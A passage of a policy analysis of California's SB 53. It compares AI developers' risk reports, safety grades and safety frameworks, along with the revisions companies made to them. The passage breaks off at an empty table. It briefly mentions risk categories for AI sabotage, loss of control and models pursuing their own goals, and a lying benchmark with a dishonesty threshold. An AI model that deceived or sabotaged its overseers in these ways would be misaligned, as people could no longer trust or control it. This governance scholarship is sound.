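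GPT-4.1 is a harder case. The act's threshold depends on computing power, regardless of what the company thinks of its model, and outsiders usually can't check the figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only two of 13 developers, IBM and Writer, disclosed the computing power used in their flagship model's final training run. The developers thought to use the most were also the most secretive about it. A company could therefore still release a model without a report, say that the model falls below the threshold, and leave the public unable to check.

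### What the Transparency Index found

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Judging by these averages alone, companies seem to have become more transparent in 2024 and less transparent in 2025.

Some of the fall comes from changes to the test, but how much is unknown. In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made the standard stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities loosely, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

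Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit their own reports, but only 30 per cent did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that submits its own report can disclose information it has never published elsewhere. Companies did this for an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024, which explains much of that year's rise. Anthropic submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to assemble one from public sources.

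The overall score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because most of the indicators concern other subjects, such as training data, water use and customer numbers. Only five of the 100 are about disclosing a model's risks and the tests for them. On these, Wan and colleagues found that companies say much more about their models' abilities than about the dangers. Twelve of the 13 developers published capability tests. Only four (Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Five developers, not including Google, Meta or xAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk.

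Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publishing pre-release test results in a model or system card as common practice. By the end of 2025, that was true of tests in general, but much less so of risk results published on time.

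All three editions of the index predate SB 53's duties, so they supply only a baseline.

### Five companies before and after

The table compares a 2025 model with a later one from each of five American developers. This sample is too small to support a statistical conclusion. Most of the 2025 entries rest on Wan and colleagues' findings and the companies' own cards. The entries for the later models come from the evidence sheets in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The third column covers biological and cyber risks, which the sheets describe in similar detail for all five companies.

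| Model | Report appeared | Biological and cyber results | Outside evaluators | Release decision explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (2025) | At release | Yes | Named | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | By June 2026 | Yes | Named | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | At release | Yes | Named | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | By June 2026 | Yes | Named | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Three weeks late | Deferred | Not named | No |
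| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | By June 2026 | Yes | At least one named | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | No risk results at release | No | Not named | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | By June 2026 | Yes | Outside tests reported | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Over a month late | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Within nine days | Yes | None listed for these risks | No |

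Anthropic and OpenAI barely changed on these measures. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* already reported that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group had found the models below the "High" threshold on each of the three dangers OpenAI tracks. For GPT-5.5, a year later, OpenAI again gave verdicts with reasons. It rated the model High but not "Critical" for cyber risk, because the model could not by itself build a complete working attack on well-defended real targets. It also named several outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

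Google's and Meta's reports changed much more. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the more serious level above it. Meta had given no risk results when it released Llama 4, but it published a long report on Muse Spark. It rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, and gave its reasons for releasing the model anyway.

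Some of the apparent improvement comes from the choice of models compared, not from the law. The baseline for Google is Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-known reporting failure of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, would have been a much stronger baseline, since the Future of Life Institute took many of its details about Gemini 3.1 Pro's testing from the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google had therefore made much of its improvement before 1 January 2026. Similarly, OpenAI would appear to have improved much more if its baseline were GPT-4.1 instead of o3.

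Meta's improvement came in 2026, but the company had also reshuffled its AI leadership, and the institute's reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk afterwards. SB 53, the earlier European duties, or the new managers' own views may have contributed.

There is no 2026 case for xAI, which is unfortunate because the company was late to start publishing system cards. In June 2026 the institute was still assessing xAI on Grok 4.1, whose card is dated 17 November 2025. That card came out much faster than Grok 4's, but it assigned the model no risk level.

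The comparison also can't show whether reports came out on time. None of the institute's 37 indicators measures how quickly a report follows a release, and "by June 2026" in the table means only that the report existed when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The comparison does show that reports covered more by 2026, at least at Google and Meta.

### The AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute also asks experts to grade the companies, which allows a comparison over roughly the same period. Its staff collect public documents and survey answers, sort them into six domains and send them to the experts. The experts give each company a letter grade in each domain against an absolute standard, and they decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages the grades.

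The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. SB 53's duties began between those dates. The changes in the table use the institute's scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3.

| Company | Risk assessment, winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
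|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | −0.7 | C+ | B− | +0.4 |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | −0.7 | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | 0 | C+ | C | −0.3 |
| Meta | D | D+ | +0.3 | D+ | C− | +0.4 |
| xAI | D | D− | −0.3 | D+ | D | −0.3 |
| *American average* | | | −0.28 | | | +0.04 |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | −1.3 | D− | D− | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | −1.0 | F | D− | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | −1.0 | F | F | 0 |
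| *Chinese average* | | | −1.10 | | | +0.23 |

SB 53 probably covers all five American companies and probably none of the Chinese ones, whose models are likely to fall below its computing threshold. The average change in the American companies' scores was 0.82 points higher than the Chinese average for risk assessment, but 0.19 points lower for safety frameworks. If the law caused both differences, it spared the American companies a 0.82-point fall in risk assessment but made their safety frameworks slightly worse compared with Chinese ones.

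Neither conclusion is believable. Alibaba Cloud, which has not published a framework, accounts for the whole Chinese gain in frameworks. The reviewers raised its grade partly because it has dedicated safety teams.

The panel shrank from eight members to seven between the two editions, as two left and one joined, and not every member grades every domain. If all seven graded a domain, a single reviewer who marked a company two letters lower would lower its average by 0.29, about the size of the changes at Meta and xAI.

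The reviewers also had different evidence in the two years. Meta did not answer the institute's survey in 2025 but did in 2026, and its risk-assessment grade rose. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell. Whether a company answered the survey could explain both changes, even if California's law had no effect. In 2026 the institute also gave its reviewers a summary of what SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require. They were free to ignore it, but it may have raised their expectations.

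The companies had also released new models. A test that was adequate for a weaker model may be inadequate for a more dangerous one, so a company that repeated last year's work could deserve a lower grade. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that their latest models scored close to the maximum on a standard type of hacking test, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

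A more basic problem with using these grades to judge a disclosure law is that the risk-assessment grade measures how rigorously a company tests, while SB 53 governs what it publishes. A company can lower its grade by disclosing more. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, reporting that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers rightly counted this as a weakness. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but the reviewers could not mark them down for what they had not disclosed.

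Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved its grade for risk assessment, so experts did not generally find the companies' risk assessments more convincing soon after the law came into force.

### Longer, more complete or more informative?

A risk report's length is easy to measure but is a poor guide to its quality. In the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, the entry on chemical and biological risk cites 19 pages of Meta's report on Muse Spark, 11 pages of Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.7 and eight pages of OpenAI's on GPT-5.5. Yet Meta received a lower grade for risk assessment (D+) than Anthropic and OpenAI (both C+). This isn't a clean test, because the grade covers more than these passages.

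A company's disclosures can be complete, in the sense of covering every subject on a list, without telling readers much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes an automated system for measuring completeness, in which three language models read a developer's public documents and vote on whether each item on a checklist is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Items on safety tests and critical risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, make up 45 per cent of the score. xAI scored about 80 per cent, among the highest of the developers. But the institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for risk assessment that winter and a D− the following summer, when one of them found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, including the lack of any data on whether its model could automate AI research.

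Both judgements can be right. SB 53's list of required summaries is more like Mamirov and colleagues' checklist than an expert panel's assessment. xAI's documents therefore show how a company could satisfy the law and still leave experts dissatisfied.

A report is informative if a reader who doubts the company's conclusion can find the evidence that should settle the matter. Even the best cards meet this standard unevenly. When xAI published the Grok 4 card, its policy was to release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The company published some test results but, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out, did not say whether Grok 4 had met that limit.

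Anthropic was more forthcoming about Claude Opus 4.7. It admitted that it was hard to be confident whether the model could help someone make known biological or chemical weapons, and said it had therefore kept its stricter safeguards. The wording is cautious, but readers could not have assumed this information. Anthropic also disclosed that its conclusion that the model could not automate AI research rests partly on a senior official's impression, from talking to colleagues and watching their work, that the model could not replace experienced researchers. This conclusion is harder to check because nobody outside the company can repeat the official's assessment.

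In the summer of 2026, the institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on the flagship model it assessed. These trials have no commercial use, so if SB 53 had discouraged tests of that kind, they should have been among the first that companies dropped.

SB 53's duties began too late to explain that, although it looks like the predicted effect. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised Anthropic in 2025, before those duties began, for leaving such a trial out of its latest round of tests. These trials are slow and expensive, and companies now release models every few months, which is probably enough to explain why they leave the trials out.

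### Would the leading companies have published anyway?

One objection is that the law required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. Seven weeks before its requirements took effect, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by SB 53 "are basically already doing these things."

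The comparison of system cards supports her for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their 2025 reports already contained most of what the act requires, and their 2026 reports look like a continuation of that practice. But her "basically" allows for several exceptions. The leading companies usually published reports, but they delayed or skipped them when it suited them. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research late and published none for GPT-4.1, and Google was late with the report on its most important model of the year.

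Defenders of the law can reply that it matters most for companies that published little, and that it stops the others from publishing less. Meta fits the first claim reasonably well, since it went from releasing Llama 4 with no risk results to publishing a detailed report on Muse Spark within about a year. xAI is a poor example because it published its first model card in August 2025, before California enacted the law.

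Companies outside California's reach disclosed less, which is another hint that the law matters. As of summer 2026, all five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had published biological or chemical risk results for the model the institute assessed. The institute found no such details for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral. In 2025 its reviewers had credited Z.ai, which had no legal duty to publish, with sharing more about its risk assessments, but in 2026 they found no details of any biological or chemical tests in its report on GLM-5.

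However, the Chinese companies also follow different rules and serve different customers, and most were well behind the leading American companies before 2026. Mistral may have stayed silent because European rules do not always require publication.

The fear that companies will become less transparent is well founded. Meta's score on the Transparency Index fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The 2025 test was stricter, which explains some of the drop, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same test and lost six points or fewer. Among the six developers scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and took the bottom two places in 2025. Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much a company's leaders care about it. Leaders' priorities can change, and a company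 with a legal duty to publish a report can still drop any detail the law doesn't require, though it must keep publishing the report.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has prevented any retreat, because there is usually no public evidence that a company would have skipped a report without the law. The most relevant case is a small one, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in July 2026 for a pair of voice models. OpenAI might once have argued that such a release didn't need a card, as it did with GPT-4.1. The law may have changed that, but OpenAI had usually published cards for lesser models before GPT-4.1, so it may have returned to its old habit.

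A better test would count the days between release and the publication of risk results for every covered model released in 2025 and 2026. The companies' own records don't make this easy. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, lists a single date for each card, either of publication or of the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, ten weeks after the card first came out, and the entry doesn't show that the original was late.

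## Why do some companies now keep two safety documents?

Under SB 53, California can penalise a covered company for breaking its framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy that predates the law and a newer compliance framework written for regulators. SB 53 obliges them to follow only the compliance framework.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

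Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what it thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law.

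Anthropic had given a different impression three months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53. It listed its Responsible Scaling Policy among the practices the bill would formalise, and said companies would face penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. A reader could reasonably have expected the policy itself to become binding.

SB 53 does not require a second document. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of these policies, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a single framework intended to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. A key shows which passages derive from which law. METR warns that the draft may not comply fully, but it suggests that Anthropic could have used one document and chose to have two.

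The two documents cover different risks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in SB 53 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in each area. The voluntary policy has its own thresholds, and since February 2026 it has not covered cyberattacks, radiological weapons or nuclear weapons.

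The two documents also differ in legal force, but the act's ban on false and misleading statements still covers the voluntary policy. If Anthropic claimed in that policy to have a safeguard it had already removed, calling the policy voluntary probably wouldn't protect the company. A broken promise about the future would be harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it at the time.

Anthropic's wording on security audits differs between its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for security audits, which it expected to include sample checks on whether its controls worked and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. Version 3.0 omits this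 passage. The nearest equivalent is a statement in the compliance framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and that they undergo independent review. This statement is enforceable but vaguer than the original passage, which was not a firm promise either.

The binding document is also harder to consult. Anthropic's website has a page with every version of the voluntary policy since 2023, but the compliance framework is on a separate portal. In early January 2026, readers could view the text there but couldn't easily download or copy it. Zhu found that Anthropic had since withdrawn three earlier versions from the portal. Readers can see Anthropic's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

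### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. The old version required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), once a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that commitment with an argument about competition. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide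 recommendations on its own.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on likely threats | The same argument, against well-resourced attackers |
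| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

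The largest loss is in security, where Anthropic had previously planned to protect its most advanced models to roughly the standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing model weights. That standard now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

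Anthropic has kept part of its pause commitment. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. But this clarification doesn't commit it to pausing, and a company in a close race may never have the significant lead that the remaining promise requires.

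The old commitment was also less firm than many people believed. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. Zhu also found that Anthropic had softened its commitment to pause in October 2024. The first version required it to pause whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures, but the second allowed it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it could not immediately provide the strongest safeguards then defined.

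Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. The lower of the old policy's two thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 keeps only a threshold close to the higher one, which is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as its models were getting close to it. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had already promised, however, to report on sabotage risks for its next models regardless.

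Version 3.0 also no longer covers radiological or nuclear weapons, and it drops the old policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as a capability under assessment without setting a formal threshold. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain the changes, and suggest that it may no longer think these risks are likely to cause a catastrophe.

That suggestion fits Anthropic's voluntary policy, which defines catastrophic risk as the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall far short of Anthropic's definition. Anthropic says in a footnote that it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. As a result, the compliance framework now covers some risks that the supposedly more ambitious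 policy leaves out.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post he wrote in a personal capacity. He said the change was first and foremost about "learning from design flaws", and denied that it was a response to a sudden rise in risk or to a recent loss of hope for regulation.

By his account, the old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Its requirement to make models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) led many departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected. But the next set of targets included protecting model weights against state-backed thieves within two years, which he thought would have required pausing AI development, possibly for years, or something with a similar effect.

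He said this put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. If Anthropic's staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could do enormous damage to the company and that he thought would bring the public little benefit. He felt great pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted its assessors to be able to describe a risk without triggering consequences that nobody at the company thought sensible.

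His account is the closest available evidence from inside a company for the idea that companies are less likely to look for bad news when finding it would hurt them. Here the harm came from Anthropic's own promise, not from a disclosure law. SB 53's maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of a long pause, so a company under this kind of pressure stands to lose much more by keeping its promises than by paying California's penalties for breaking them.

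Karnofsky also argued that thresholds assume a clear line between safe and dangerous models, when the evidence often doesn't establish that a model is either. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that if Anthropic had paused in such a situation, outsiders would have seen the pause as a false alarm and competitors would have benefited.

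One commenter on the post did not accept that this was an ordinary revision. The commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed warnings that the company would change its security targets before it had to meet them. Karnofsky had conceded part of this in the post, writing that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing on its own.

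Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to play down the extra risk. They preferred the option it chose, which was to drop the promise openly and offer other measures in return, including a public roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models as a group. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

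Their preference for honesty is reasonable, because a promise that a company will not keep gives outsiders false comfort. But it doesn't answer the critics' strongest point, which is that a public promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund themselves doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause. The rewrite makes it easier for Anthropic both to admit that a model is dangerous and to release it.

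There is no good evidence that SB 53 caused the rewrite. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed the act, and does not cite the act as a reason. Anthropic's explanation is about competition. The October 2024 softening of the pause also came before the law.

SB 53 could still have made the rewrite easier. Anthropic already covered cyber, radiological and nuclear risks in its compliance framework, so it could drop them from the voluntary policy and still address them. But the law probably would not have protected the pause commitment even if Anthropic had used a single document. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes a justification, and Anthropic published its reasons on the same day.

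### What OpenAI's second document adds

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then, it presumably relied on its Preparedness Framework or some other document. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller framework OpenAI keeps under the EU Code.

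Much of what OpenAI's second document adds is administrative. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe. It describes how staff decide whether an incident is reportable and puts the legal department in charge of updates. OpenAI also promises an annual review and a public changelog, with reasons for the changes, within 30 days of a material update. This combines California's deadline with the EU Code's changelog.

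The new document also covers more risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the categories in the Preparedness Framework, and the table compares them with those in the other three documents.

| Risk | Anthropic, compliance framework | Anthropic, voluntary policy (3.0) | OpenAI, governance framework | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
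| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes, but without their own tiers | For further research |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Sabotage | Yes | Related research on autonomy |
| Automated AI research | Not listed in the announcement | Yes | As part of loss of control | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed in the announcement | No | Yes, but without tiers | No |

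Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, was probably added more because of European rules than Californian ones. METR's draft takes this risk and three others from the EU Code, but it does not appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI has not set any tiers for it, and says it may be better to watch for manipulation after release than to test models for it beforehand. The law probably prompted this disclosure, but readers mainly learn from it that OpenAI has not yet worked out how to assess the risk.

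For the other three kinds of risk, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability. The highest cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI applied a similar test when it concluded that GPT-5.5 was below its "Critical" level, so readers of its system cards would have learned little new from this tier.

OpenAI firmly commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the risk remaining after existing safeguards is above acceptable levels. This sounds like the promise that Anthropic had just dropped, but it appears in a document that California can enforce. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

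OpenAI is more guarded about outside experts, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain" their input. In practice it does more, since it named several outside evaluators in its report on GPT-5.5. Zhu found that in April 2025 OpenAI had already replaced a commitment to keep enabling government and research access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, so lawyers and the new law probably don't fully explain the wording.

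### Companies that appear to use one document

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each appear to rely on one public framework. The evidence is indirect. All four revised their existing frameworks in 2026, and two of the revisions contain signs that the companies were adapting them to new laws.

Microsoft's is the clearest case. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. Zhu quotes Microsoft's explanation that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require an annual review. A legal minimum therefore seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary commitment, which is what critics of mandatory disclosure feared. The commitment is a minor one, but Microsoft itself gave regulation as the reason. (Its policy has long had the title Frontier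 Governance Framework, which OpenAI later used for its second document.)

xAI dropped a number. Its policy in December 2025 had been to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026 it replaced this limit with general criteria for accepting "systemic risk", a term from European law. The old limit was remarkably lax, but an outsider could have checked it.

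Meta changed its rule for models that reach its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new rule matches Meta's decision to release Muse Spark with safeguards, so Meta had a commercial reason for the change whether or not the law played a part. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) records that Meta also renamed the document containing the rule the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

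In September 2025, before SB 53 became law, Google DeepMind deleted the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. By Zhu's coding, its 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

### Protecting ambition or limiting liability?

The argument for two documents is that a single, legally binding one would become cautious throughout. If Anthropic committed in its binding framework to a goal it had a 60 per cent chance of reaching, it would have a 40 per cent chance of a violation, and its lawyers would probably advise it to leave the goal out. In a voluntary policy, it can publish the goal and accept some embarrassment if it fails. On this view, readers learn the minimum they can rely on from the binding framework and the company's real ambitions from the voluntary policy.

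Critics can say that this arrangement gives the company public credit for its ambitious policy, while the state can enforce only the cautious one. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement makes this criticism harder to dismiss. In it, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly gave up its best-known commitment, citing competition. That commitment was in the document that the law did not oblige it to follow.

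Anthropic has also called for stronger regulation, which is at odds with the idea that it is trying to minimise its legal duties. In June 2026, it proposed that developers be required to test for a set list of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act on them (Anthropic, 2026). Such a law would also bind its competitors, so the proposal is consistent with its argument that it cannot bear the burden of caution alone. The law would still give Anthropic more enforceable duties than it has now.

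The voluntary frameworks made few precise promises to begin with, so the vagueness of a compliance framework does not by itself show that lawyers weakened it. In December 2025, researchers scored twelve developers' voluntary frameworks against 65 criteria, in what Zhu calls the most thorough assessment to date. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

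A better test would follow individual promises from the old voluntary policies into the compliance frameworks. If most were carried over without being weakened, those frameworks would be more than a legal minimum. Anthropic's promise of security audits became less detailed, but one example is not enough to establish a pattern. A full comparison would require the compliance frameworks that Anthropic has withdrawn.

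If keeping two documents protects ambition, the voluntary policies should also become bolder once the other document carries the legal risk. Anthropic's record is mixed. It dropped its pause and security commitments but added the roadmap and Risk Reports. In April 2026 it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. OpenAI does not seem to have used the freedom to be bolder, since *The Conscience Fallacy* still cited the April 2025 Preparedness Framework in November 2026.

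If legal risk leads companies to make weaker commitments, those with only one safety document should have weakened theirs in 2026. By Zhu's coding, Microsoft and xAI weakened more commitments than they strengthened, while Google DeepMind and Meta did the opposite. Four companies are too few to show whether legal risk has this effect, and their motives are mostly unknown.

Anthropic's roadmap may eventually provide the most direct evidence. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two of its goals, but a company would willingly report success in any kind of document. The case for a separate voluntary policy depends more on what Anthropic does when it misses a goal. If it reports the failure plainly and keeps setting difficult goals, it will have published something that a lawyer would probably have kept out of a binding framework. If it quietly replaces difficult goals with easier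 ones, the critics' explanation will look much more likely.

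## Do companies say what they changed when they revise a framework?

When an AI company revises its framework, it usually explains the main ideas behind the new version but leaves readers to find many of the individual changes themselves. In the September 2026 study *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute counted 392 material changes across eight revisions. The companies' own explanations clearly identified only 140 of them.

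SB 53 requires a company to explain why it made a material modification to its framework, but the company can write an honest and detailed explanation without listing what changed.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with nine related documents and the developers' accounts of their revisions. Five developers had only one numbered or dated version. The other seven (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver) had made 19 revisions in total. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 records.

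A commitment here is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it says it "must" or only "may" do something. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu found the passage on the same subject in the newer version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence, the people responsible for it, or how much the company would disclose.

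Zhu then classified the change as announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu called the change partially announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment, or its group of commitments, without giving the direction or substance of the change. If the explanation mentioned neither, Zhu called the change silent.

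There are two versions of the silent revision rate, because people can reasonably disagree about partial announcements. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number that are silent, then:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*
- lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation. For these, the strict rate was (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate was 118 ÷ 392, or 30 per cent. The other four, all xAI's, have no rate because xAI published no explanation of them.

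Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how the coding works. Under the February 2025 version, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. In September 2025 the company deleted "can or" and "e.g. 2x", and replaced the dates with "historical rates".

Zhu coded this as a material weakening because the threshold had lost its number. That reason is questionable because Zhu's coding rules treat anything introduced by "e.g." as an illustration that a company can drop without changing its rule. But the other edit supports the same code, because the old wording required only that a model *could* speed up research that much, while the new wording requires that someone has already used it to do so.

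In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions of these thresholds, but did not say that one threshold had become harder to reach. Zhu therefore coded the change as partially announced, so it counts as silent on the strict measure but not on the lenient one.

### What the explanations left out

The table lists the eight revisions in order of publication.

| Revision | New version | Form of explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
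|---|---|---|---|---|---|
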